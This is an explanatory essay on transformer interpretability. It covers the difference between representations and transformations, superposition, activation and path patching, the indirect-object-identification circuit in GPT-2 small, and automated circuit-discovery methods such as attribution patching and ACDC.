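# Analysing Transformations and Representations in Transformers: What Circuits, Probes and Sparse Autoencoders Can Establish

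## What are representations and transformations in a transformer?

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Most current language models are transformers. Developers specify how a model learns, but training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the finished model does. Interpretability researchers try to find out how such a model arrives at its outputs. They study its representations by asking what information the numbers computed inside the model carry while it processes a text. They study its transformations by asking which operations produce that information and which turn it into an output.

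Researchers can often learn about a model's representations without learning about its transformations, or the reverse. A simple classifier may be able to tell from a model's internal numbers whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, but that result does not show which part of the model computed this or whether any later part depends on it. Researchers may also know that deleting one component ruins the model's grammar without knowing what information that component passed on.

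### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each input token in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. That vector is the initial state of the residual stream at the token's position. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is a standard subject of interpretability experiments, the residual stream has 768 numbers per position, and 12 layers act on it.

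Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each of these adds a vector to the stream. In shorthand:

x′ = x + attention(x) + MLP(x)

Here x is the stream before the layer and x′ is the stream after it. In the standard design, the MLP comes second and its input includes what attention has added, so the last term is strictly MLP(x + attention(x)). The formula also leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each block. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, unrolls the update across all layers to show that the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. This is a large part of why transformers lend themselves to analysis, since a researcher can separate the sum into its terms and examine what each component contributed.

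An attention block consists of several attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, which move information between positions. A head computes three shorter vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, gives a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors with those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it adds to the stream.

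The MLP processes each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden units between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons, and GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them per layer. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation.

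After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token.

Activations change with every input, while the weights stay the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the program's memory. Understanding the program requires understanding both. A reader can't understand a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, and x and y get their meaning from what the program does with them elsewhere.

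### Two inputs and one neuron

A very small network shows the distinction exactly. It has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and a single neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1). For the input pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), a + b − 1 is −1, 0, 0 and 1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the neuron's activation is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.

A representation is how activations carry information. In this example, the first input number carries a and the second carries b, so anyone who knows the layout can read off both values. A transformation is an operation, fixed by the weights, that turns some activations into others. The weights here (1 and 1, with a constant of −1) compute "a AND b" from the two inputs.

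Neither statement follows from the other. If the constant were 0 instead of −1, the inputs would still carry exactly a and b, but the neuron would return 0, 1, 1 and 2, which is the number of inputs equal to 1. Someone who had only the weights would know that the neuron computes a conjunction, but not what a and b mean. For example, a might mean "the previous token is New" and b might mean "the current token is York".

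The neuron's output, n, is itself an activation that represents, for any later layer, the fact that both inputs are 1. The output of one operation can therefore be an input to the next. With n available, a linear operation can also compute XOR (exactly one of the inputs is 1), which equals a + b − 2n but is not a weighted sum of a and b alone. Transformer blocks add to the stream and do not overwrite it, so a, b and n can all be present in it at once. Computing AND would then make XOR available to any later linear operation, whether or not the model uses it.

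The claim that this neuron computes AND is also limited. It holds for inputs of 0 and 1, but the neuron returns 1 when a = 2 and b = 0. Descriptions of components in real models are similarly limited, because researchers check them on particular sets of texts.

### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a property or variable that a model represents. In the toy network "both inputs are 1" has a neuron to itself. In larger models a feature more often corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of the numbers in an activation vector. If features are directions, an activation h is roughly a sum,

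h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction of one feature and each α is the strength with which that feature is present. The dot product of h with φ₁ then gives an estimate of α₁. This linear picture fits many cases but not all. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, cite language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, and that use the circle for calendar arithmetic.

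Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition of "feature". Olah found problems with the obvious candidates. Defining a feature as a property that people can put into words excludes anything a model has learned that people do not understand, while defining it as any function of the input makes an arbitrary blend of "car" and "cat" as much a feature as "car" is. Bereska and Gavves define features as units that do not decompose into simpler independent factors. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation to predict the presence of a concept and to causally affect how the model behaves. This causal condition puts into the definition something that experiments have to find out. A direction can predict a concept without affecting the model's behaviour, and much of the research on representations is about this difference between prediction and effect. It seems safer to let "feature"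 mean a represented property and to treat its use by the model as a separate claim.

Inspecting neurons one at a time is not a reliable way to find features, because some neurons respond to several different things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and found that many had a clear subject but others did not, including one that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, though researchers still dispute how far this applies to large language models.

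For example, suppose a vector of two numbers has to hold three features, whose directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two of these directions is −½. When only the first feature is present, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU sets the two false readings to zero. When the first and second are present together, each of their readings falls from 1 to ½. The scheme therefore causes little error as long as features seldom occur together.

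Bereska and Gavves summarise experiments on this trade-off. A network had to compress a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then rebuild the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). With five features and two dimensions, the network represented more of the features as each became rarer. Larger spaces have room for far more features, because a space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles.

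The term "circuit" concerns transformations. A circuit is a set of nodes in the network, and the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out a particular behaviour. The toy network is a circuit with nodes a, b and n and two connections of weight 1. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that detects cars by combining earlier features, with wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron. The connections spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and Olah and colleagues introduce the word "superposition" to describe this.

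In that work the nodes of a circuit are features. Transformer researchers often use whole components as nodes instead. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a circuit of two attention heads that continues repeated text. In the input "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", the tokeniser splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". The first head records at "urs" that the previous token was "D". At the final "D", the second head uses that record to find "urs" and raises its score as the next token.

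The choice of nodes affects how much a circuit analysis depends on understanding representations. A researcher can map a circuit of attention heads while knowing little about the vectors that pass between them. To map a circuit of features, someone must first find the features, and polysemantic neurons make that harder. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which nobody can consider individually.

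### How the field came to divide

Research on the representations of language models came first. Barez and colleagues write that it flourished from 2016 to 2019, when researchers in natural language processing trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, to look for syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. This work produced a long catalogue of what activations contain. Some researchers also used this evidence about representations to draw conclusions about transformations, the sequence of operations a model performs. Davies and Khakzar (2024) recount in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that probes for surface properties did best in the early layers of the model BERT, probes for syntax in later layers, and probes for meaning in layers later still. This led to the hypothesis that BERT processes language in the same order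 as a traditional language-processing pipeline.

*Zoom In*, the essay that gave the field the word "circuit", came from computer vision and proposed studying both representations and transformations. It made three claims, which it labelled speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. It closely joined the first two claims in its seven arguments that certain InceptionV1 neurons detect curves. Four concern what activates the neurons, such as photographs of curves, artificial curves and curves at different angles. The other three concern how earlier neurons build the detector, how later neurons use it, and whether a version with weights set by hand behaves like the original.

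The separation in vocabulary has a partly social origin, which Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace to two research communities. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier and which dominated interpretability in computer vision. That contrast made sense in computer vision, but when researchers from this community turned to language models in 2021, others had already spent years studying model internals with probes, attention maps and experiments on single neurons. The newcomers, many of whom had come to the subject through concern about AI risk, published mostly on blogs and forums until mid-2023, while the older community published at computational linguistics conferences. Each knew little of the other's work, and the older community complained that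 the newer one was reinventing its tools.

As a result, the word "mechanistic" does not reliably indicate what a study examines. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings in use, from a strict one (research that identifies causal mechanisms inside the model) to one that covers all interpretability research. They also describe sparse autoencoders, which the newer community favours, as an unsupervised relative of the linear probe. The split between the two communities was not between studying representations and studying transformations.

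Later surveys nonetheless divide the methods roughly along that line. Rai and colleagues separate the study of features from the study of circuits because studying features shows what activations encode, but not how the model extracts that information or what it does with it. Davies and Khakzar distinguish semantic interpretation, the study of what representations a model learns and uses, from algorithmic interpretation, the study of what operations it performs over them. They borrow from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the representations and algorithm it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. They place both kinds of interpretation at Marr's middle level, but He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who also start from Marr, place circuit studies at the level of physical parts. The disagreement is understandable,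 because a list of attention heads is a list of parts and becomes an algorithm only when someone can say what each head computes.

The distinction between representations and transformations is separate from the one between observation and intervention, since researchers can observe or intervene on either. They intervene on a representation when they add a direction to the residual stream and watch the output change, and they observe a transformation when they read a weight matrix without running the model. Bereska and Gavves treat the two distinctions separately, covering features and circuits as concepts in one chapter and observational and interventional methods in another.

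According to *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026), existing methods either describe static representations or intervene at isolated points, so they cannot show whether a change from one layer to the next computes something new or only rewrites the same content in new coordinates. For example, swapping the positions of a and b in the toy network would change the activations without computing anything new.

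### The same division in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about the brain. David Barack and John Krakauer distinguish two views of how neural activity explains cognition, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington and the physicist John Hopfield. The Sherringtonian view explains cognition by operations at the nodes of a circuit, where particular neurons receive signals, transform them and pass them on along particular connections. The Hopfieldian view explains it by representational spaces, which whole populations of neurons realise, and by movement within those spaces or transformations between them. In this view, individual neurons and their wiring help to explain the spaces but are secondary.

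The Sherringtonian view is often illustrated with an experiment in which monkeys watch a field of moving dots and indicate the main direction of motion with their eyes. On this account, neurons in one visual area respond to motion, neurons in a second area add up this evidence over time, and the eyes move when the total reaches a threshold. The corresponding experiment for the Hopfieldian view has monkeys remember a sequence of images. Researchers estimated how many independent ways the activity of a population of prefrontal neurons could vary, and found that the number was lower on trials where the monkey made a mistake. The Hopfieldian account explains the errors by this drop, which is a property of the population and not of any single neuron.

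Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view, but they insist that an explanation of behaviour must identify transformations as well as representations. Their notion of representation is also stricter than the one common in interpretability. A representation must be about something, can be accurate or inaccurate, can occur without its usual cause, and must help the system produce behaviour. Information that a probe can extract but the model never uses would not qualify. Philosophers have also disputed how representation relates to computation, as *Representation biases* (2025) notes, so interpretability researchers have no settled definition to borrow.

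The toy network's transformation can be described in both ways. As a node, the neuron takes two signals with weights of 1 and fires when both are on. In the spatial description, the four input pairs are the corners of a square, and the neuron lifts one corner into a third dimension. A plane can then separate the XOR cases from the rest, which no straight line could do on the flat square. The two views therefore differ in emphasis and unit of analysis (neurons and connections for one, populations and directions for the other), but both include operations. The same holds in AI research, where He and colleagues link the Hopfieldian view to representation engineering, which starts from a model's representations of concepts and edits them. The analogy with the brain is limited because researchers can read every weight in a transformer and set any activation to any value, so they can check one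 description against the other in a way that is rarely possible in a monkey's brain.

### The methods and their questions

The methods below examine different things, so their results can support different claims. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that a model represents from information that it uses, and finding that a component matters from explaining what it does. Small changes of method can change which of these a study addresses. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, give nearly identical formulas for a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder. Both encode an activation x as a short list of active units, f = ReLU(Wx + b), but the autoencoder learns to reconstruct x, whereas the transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output for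 x.

| Method | What it examines | Question it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations at a chosen layer | Can a small classifier predict a given property from them? |
| Logit lens | An intermediate activation, read through the model's final output map | Which next tokens does it already favour? |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary | Which recurring directions make them up? |
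| Steering | A direction in activation space | How does behaviour change when researchers add or remove it? |
| Activation patching | An activation, with its value from another input put in its place | Does the output depend on it? |
| Path patching | Chosen connections between components | Along which route does the effect travel? |
| Circuit analysis | A subgraph of components or features | Which parts carry out a behaviour, and what does each do? |
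| Weight analysis | The matrices of attention heads and MLPs | What operation do the weights define? |
| Transcoder | The input and output of an MLP | Which sparse operations can stand in for it? |
| Attribution graph | The features active on one prompt | How do they contribute to one another and to the output? |
| Interchange intervention | A hypothesised algorithm and the model, side by side | Do they still agree when researchers set the same variable in both? |

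## How do researchers find the components that cause a behaviour?

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, and many of them contribute little to any one behaviour. To find the ones that matter, researchers change an activation and check whether the output changes. The standard experiment is activation patching, which replaces an activation with the value it took on another input. Variants include causal tracing, resample ablation and interchange intervention.

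### Activation patching

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". To find out which parts of GPT-2 small choose between the two names, a researcher needs a second sentence that is as similar as possible but has the other answer, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The original sentence is the clean input. The altered one is the counterfactual input, which many papers call the corrupted input. The experiment then has five steps:

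1. Run the model on the clean input and store (cache) its activations.
2. Run the model on the counterfactual input and record the output.
3. Choose an activation to test, for example the output of one attention head.
4. Run the model on the counterfactual input again, but replace the chosen activation with its stored clean value. Everything after it computes as usual.
5. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean answer.

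The researcher repeats the last three steps for every activation of interest. An activation can be large, such as the whole residual stream at one position, or as small as a single neuron.

The last step needs a metric. For IOI the usual one is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale it so that 0 means no change from the counterfactual run and 1 means full recovery of the clean result:

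recovered share = (patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean input, −3 on the counterfactual input and 1.5 after patching. The recovered share is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75.

A high score can be misleading when the two inputs mirror each other in this way. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that a patch that merely erased the model's preferences, giving every token the same logit, would produce a logit difference of 0 and therefore a recovered share of 0.5. It therefore helps to check whether the logit of "Mary" rose or only the logit of "John" fell.

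Even so, the logit difference has advantages over the alternatives, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains. Logits are a roughly linear function of the residual stream, so the contributions of different components roughly add up. Probabilities do not add up this way, because adding 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is even less useful for exploratory work, because it changes only when a patch changes the model's top answer. The logit difference is also unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally, such as one that only detects that a name should come next.

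The choice of counterfactual input determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching between this prompt and "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark. Patching between the original prompt and an Italian translation would instead find the parts that register the language, and might miss the recall of the fact. Some data already contains such pairs. For example, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score answers to help train other models), uses the preferred and rejected answers in preference data as its two inputs.

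Researchers can also intervene without a second sentence by setting an activation to zero (zero ablation), setting it to its average over a dataset (mean ablation), or adding random noise to the embeddings of the important words to create a counterfactual. These methods are easier to apply, but they can put the model into states that it never reaches on real text. Zhang and Nanda tested how much this matters for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. With random noise, the effect of patching MLPs peaked sharply around layer 16, which earlier work had taken as evidence that middle layers retrieve facts. When they replaced the subject with a similar one, the peak was two to five times lower and no longer stood out. The noise result therefore depends on the method, though they do not conclude that it is an illusion.

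### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The procedure above, called denoising, puts clean values into a counterfactual run to test whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Researchers can also do the reverse, called noising, and put counterfactual values into a clean run to test whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

These tests can pick out different components in the same circuit. Suppose components A and B both feed into C, and only C affects the output directly. All three have the value 1 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual input.

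| Patch to one component | If C = A AND B | If C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising (clean value into counterfactual run) | Only C restores the output | A, B and C each restore it |
| Noising (counterfactual value into clean run) | A, B and C each break the output | Only C breaks it |

With an AND gate, denoising A alone has no effect because B is still 0, so an experimenter who used only denoising would miss both inputs. With an OR gate, noising A alone has no effect because B is still 1, so an experimenter who used only noising would miss both. In transformers, a head that needs information from an earlier head behaves like part of an AND gate, and heads that duplicate one another's work behave like an OR gate.

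Denoising can find a complete cross-section of a circuit, a point through which all the relevant information passes, without finding the parts upstream of it. This is because a late component's clean value already reflects everything that earlier components did on the clean input. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the counterfactual input consists of random words, denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, even though the circuit also needs the head. Noising reveals the head, the neuron and both words.

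### Direct effects and path patching

Patching a component can also change every later component that reads from it, so the measured result is the component's total effect, which combines its direct effect on the output with its indirect effects through other components. These effects can partly cancel. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit difference on the clean input and nothing on the counterfactual input, while a later head B reads A's output and subtracts 1.5 in response. Patching A's counterfactual output into the clean run removes both contributions, so the logit difference falls by only 0.5 and A appears unimportant, even though its direct effect is 2.

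Ordinary patching can miss important components for several reasons, including cancellation. When Zhang and Nanda patched the output of one head at a time on the IOI task and measured the logit difference, their detection rule found only one of the three heads that earlier research had identified as writing the correct name. The earlier research used path patching, a more selective method that Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced for this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022).

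Path patching measures the effect that one component, the sender, has through its direct connection to chosen receivers. A receiver can be the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits, or the query, key or value input of a later attention head. The algorithm runs the model four times:

1. Run the model on the original input and, separately, on the new input. Store all activations from both runs.
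2. Run the model on the original input again. Give the sender its value from the new input, and freeze every other attention head at its value from the original input. MLPs and normalisation steps recompute.
3. During this third run, record the value that each receiver would now have. The other heads are frozen and can't pass on the change, so any difference at a receiver came from the sender without passing through another head.
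4. Run the model on the original input a last time, without the frozen heads. Set each receiver to its recorded value and let everything after it compute normally.
5. Compare the logit difference in this run with that of the unpatched model. Wang and colleagues average the result over more than 200 pairs of inputs.

In the example above, path patching from A to the logits would keep B frozen at −1.5 and show a fall of 2. Path patching from A to B would leave A's own contribution in place and show a rise of 1.5. The two effects add up to the total fall of 0.5. In this set-up, a "direct" effect may still pass through MLPs between the sender and the receiver.

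*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extends the method to any set of paths. If a network has two layers, f₀ and f₁, and each adds its output to the residual stream, the network's output is f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. The input x appears four times, once for each path from input to output. To test the hypothesis that only some paths matter, a researcher can give the original input to those copies of x and a different input to the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change. The proportion explained is 100% if the output never changes, and 0% if the hypothesis does no better than the claim that no path matters.

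They applied this test to the standard two-head explanation of how models continue repeated text, as in the "Dursley" example. In a small transformer with two layers of attention and no MLPs, the explanation was correct but incomplete. Its paths accounted for only 28.2% of what the later heads contributed. Adding paths by which the other first-layer heads pass on information about the same tokens raised the figure to 48.6%, and matching up to three recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. The researchers then noticed that one of the later heads also used a simpler mechanism to repeat words that had already occurred. Including the paths for that mechanism brought the total to 73.5%.

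### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to produce what was then the most detailed account of how a language model carries out a natural-language task. Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. This is a lenient standard because it only compares the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) counts correct answers instead, and puts the model's accuracy at about 80%. For the counterfactual sentences, Wang and colleagues kept the grammar but used three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to", so that no name was the obvious answer.

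Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. With the logits as the receiver, they tried every head as the sender and found that only a few in the last layers had a large direct effect. Three of these, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer comes first, and both numbers start from zero), raised the logit difference and gave an average of 59% of their attention to the indirect object. To check whether these heads copy what they attend to, the researchers passed the vectors for names through each head's value and output matrices and then through the unembedding. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lowered the logit of the name they attended to. The researchers speculate that these negative name movers make the model's predictions less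 confident, which would reduce the penalty for confident mistakes during training.

The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head's queries help to determine which tokens it attends to, so the researchers made the name movers' queries the receivers. This identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four connections together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads are called S-inhibition heads because they normally suppress attention to the subject.

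Path patching showed that these connections matter, but it could not show what information they carry. For that, Wang and colleagues designed further inputs that changed the names, their positions or both, and patched in the output of the S-inhibition heads from each. They found two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. The logit difference was approximately

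2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

where each signal is 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and the name signal is 0 if it refers to an unrelated name. The heads therefore communicate mainly by pointing to a place in the sentence, and less by passing on the name itself. This finding concerns a representation, and it took a different set of counterfactual inputs to obtain it.

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so the next step was to find which earlier components put the information there. Path patching with the S-inhibition heads' values as the receivers identified four earlier heads. Two attend from the second "John" back to the first. The other two attend to the token just after the first "John", as the later head does in the mechanism for repeated text. Another round of path patching, with the keys of the second pair as the receivers, found the heads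 that record the previous token. Further checks added a few weaker members of these classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has already occurred |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition by way of the previous token heads |
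| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

Wang and colleagues found the last class when they removed all three name movers. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, most of which had contributed little before, now wrote the correct name. The researchers suspect that this results from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy, but they have not established this. It is a real example of the OR gate, because noising the name movers makes them look much less important than they are in normal operation.

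### Testing the circuit

The complete circuit has 26 heads, each active at particular token positions, and makes up 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position. Wang and colleagues tested it against three criteria. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over the three-name sentences. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the circuit's.

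Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model. The circuit's score, F(C), differed from the model's score, F(M), by 0.46. This is 13% of the model's 3.56 and is the basis for the claim that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance. Faithfulness alone is a weak test. If a model contains two identical circuits joined by an OR gate, either one is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentions only one leaves out half of the mechanism. A simpler circuit of 13 heads came closer to the full model's score, with a difference of only 0.1, even though it leaves out the backup and negative name movers.

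Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. The researchers remove the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the full model, and compare F(C∖K) with F(M∖K). If the circuit includes everything the model uses, the performance of both should fall equally. They could not test every set, because there are exponentially many. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced small differences, though not for the 13-head circuit. But when an algorithm searched for the most damaging sets one head at a time, it found differences of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the test. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation, so the result did not show exactly what was missing.

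Minimality requires every head in the circuit to contribute. Because heads can be redundant, removing one may have no visible effect, so the test allows the researcher to remove others first. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads already removed, removing head 8.10 reduced the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head passed, meaning that its removal in some such test changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, though for several backup heads the change was not much larger. Researchers dispute how much these numbers establish and whether other circuits would score equally well.

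### Faster estimates and automated search

The IOI study required many runs of a small model, and the computation needed for patching grows quickly with model size. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Testing each would take a separate run.

Attribution patching avoids this by estimating all the effects at once. Nanda developed it while at Anthropic. If a is an activation in the run to be patched, a′ is its replacement and m is the metric, then the estimated effect of the patch is

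(a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The gradient ∂m/∂a gives the change in the metric for a very small change in the activation, and the formula assumes that the same rate holds all the way from a to a′. One run on each input supplies the activations, and one backward pass computes ∂m/∂a for every activation in the model. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than separately patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. In a trial on the IOI task, the estimates were good for the outputs, queries, keys and values of individual heads, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP, where a patch changes too much at once for a linear estimate to hold.

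The estimate can also be badly wrong when a is a single number. Suppose the metric m is 3a when a is below 1 and 3 otherwise. If a is 2 on the clean input and a′ is 0, patching reduces m from 3 to 0. But m is flat at a = 2, so the gradient there is zero and attribution patching estimates no effect.

Integrated gradients, a method from earlier work on attributing predictions to parts of the input, reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. With five points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), the gradients are 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 1.2, so the estimated effect is −2 × 1.2 = −2.4, much closer to the true value of −3. More points would bring it closer. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, blend the embeddings of the two inputs in this way and also use five steps. The resulting circuits reproduced the model's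 behaviour better than those from the plain estimate on several tasks, and about as well on the others.

Kramár and colleagues found that the flat regions occur in practice when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. They address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and estimating only what follows. They also describe errors that arise when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is −2 and the indirect effect is 1.9, for a total of −0.1. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is 5% too high, the estimated total is −0.005, and a component that should have ranked fairly high drops far down the list. To prevent this, they repeat the estimate with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the results. They recommend using attribution patching as a filter, then checking the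 highest-ranked candidates with activation patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the linear formula.

Finding a whole circuit also requires testing the edges, which are the connections between components. Each component's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier ones, so a researcher can patch a single term in that sum. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each component, it replaces the incoming edges one at a time with their counterfactual values and measures how much the model's predictions differ from those of the full model. If replacing an edge increases that difference by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC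 removes the edge permanently. The remaining edges form the circuit.

ACDC did well on a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand, and these included every type of component in the known circuit. It was less reliable on the IOI task, where it missed the negative name movers when the metric was the logit difference, because removing them improves that metric. With a metric that penalises any change in the predictions, it recovered them only at very low thresholds. Conmy and colleagues also found that results varied with the metric and the counterfactual inputs, and in one case with the order in which the algorithm tried the edges.

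Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the one-by-one tests with attribution patching, scored all the edges together and kept the highest-scoring ones. Overall, this matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did, even though the individual scores were poor estimates of the effects that patching would have measured. On one task, they explained only 27% of the variance in those effects and were typically about twice as large. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that the search depends more on ranking the edges correctly than on estimating the size of their effects accurately. Researchers can now cross-check the methods fairly easily, since toolkits such as *CircuitKIT* (2026) include several of them.

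All these programs find the parts of a circuit but don't interpret them. Agents that use language models could attempt the interpretation too, but the IOI circuit is a poor test of them. It is already famous, so an agent that seems to rediscover it may be recalling it from training. In a response printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the circuit's main classes of heads, though it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, where most of the authors worked.

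### What a patching result establishes

A patching experiment can establish that a component matters to the difference in output between the chosen inputs, and only for inputs of that kind. It does not by itself establish what the component does. Nanda patched the residual stream on the IOI task and found that the decisive information is at the second "John" in the early layers and moves to the end of the sentence around layers 7 and 8. This fits the account given by Wang and colleagues, in which the model detects the repetition at the second "John" and sends the result onwards. The finding would fit equally well if the model sent the name "John" to the end and checked for repetition there. Attention patterns and the experiments with altered names and positions helped to decide between these accounts.

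A component may also matter only because it passes on what an earlier one computed. *Weight Patching* (2026) addresses this by comparing a model with a further-trained version of itself and looking for the components whose changed weights are the source of a new behaviour.

The results also depend on what the researchers held fixed. The IOI circuit contains no MLPs because Wang and colleagues chose to study attention heads and left all the MLPs in place. When they removed every MLP after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the wrong name scored higher than the right one. The claim that the 26 heads perform the task therefore applies only when the MLPs are left in place.

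A list of components can pass the test on a set of inputs and still be incomplete, even for those inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. Any majority of them determines the outcome, so an explanation that lists only that majority would pass the test perfectly.

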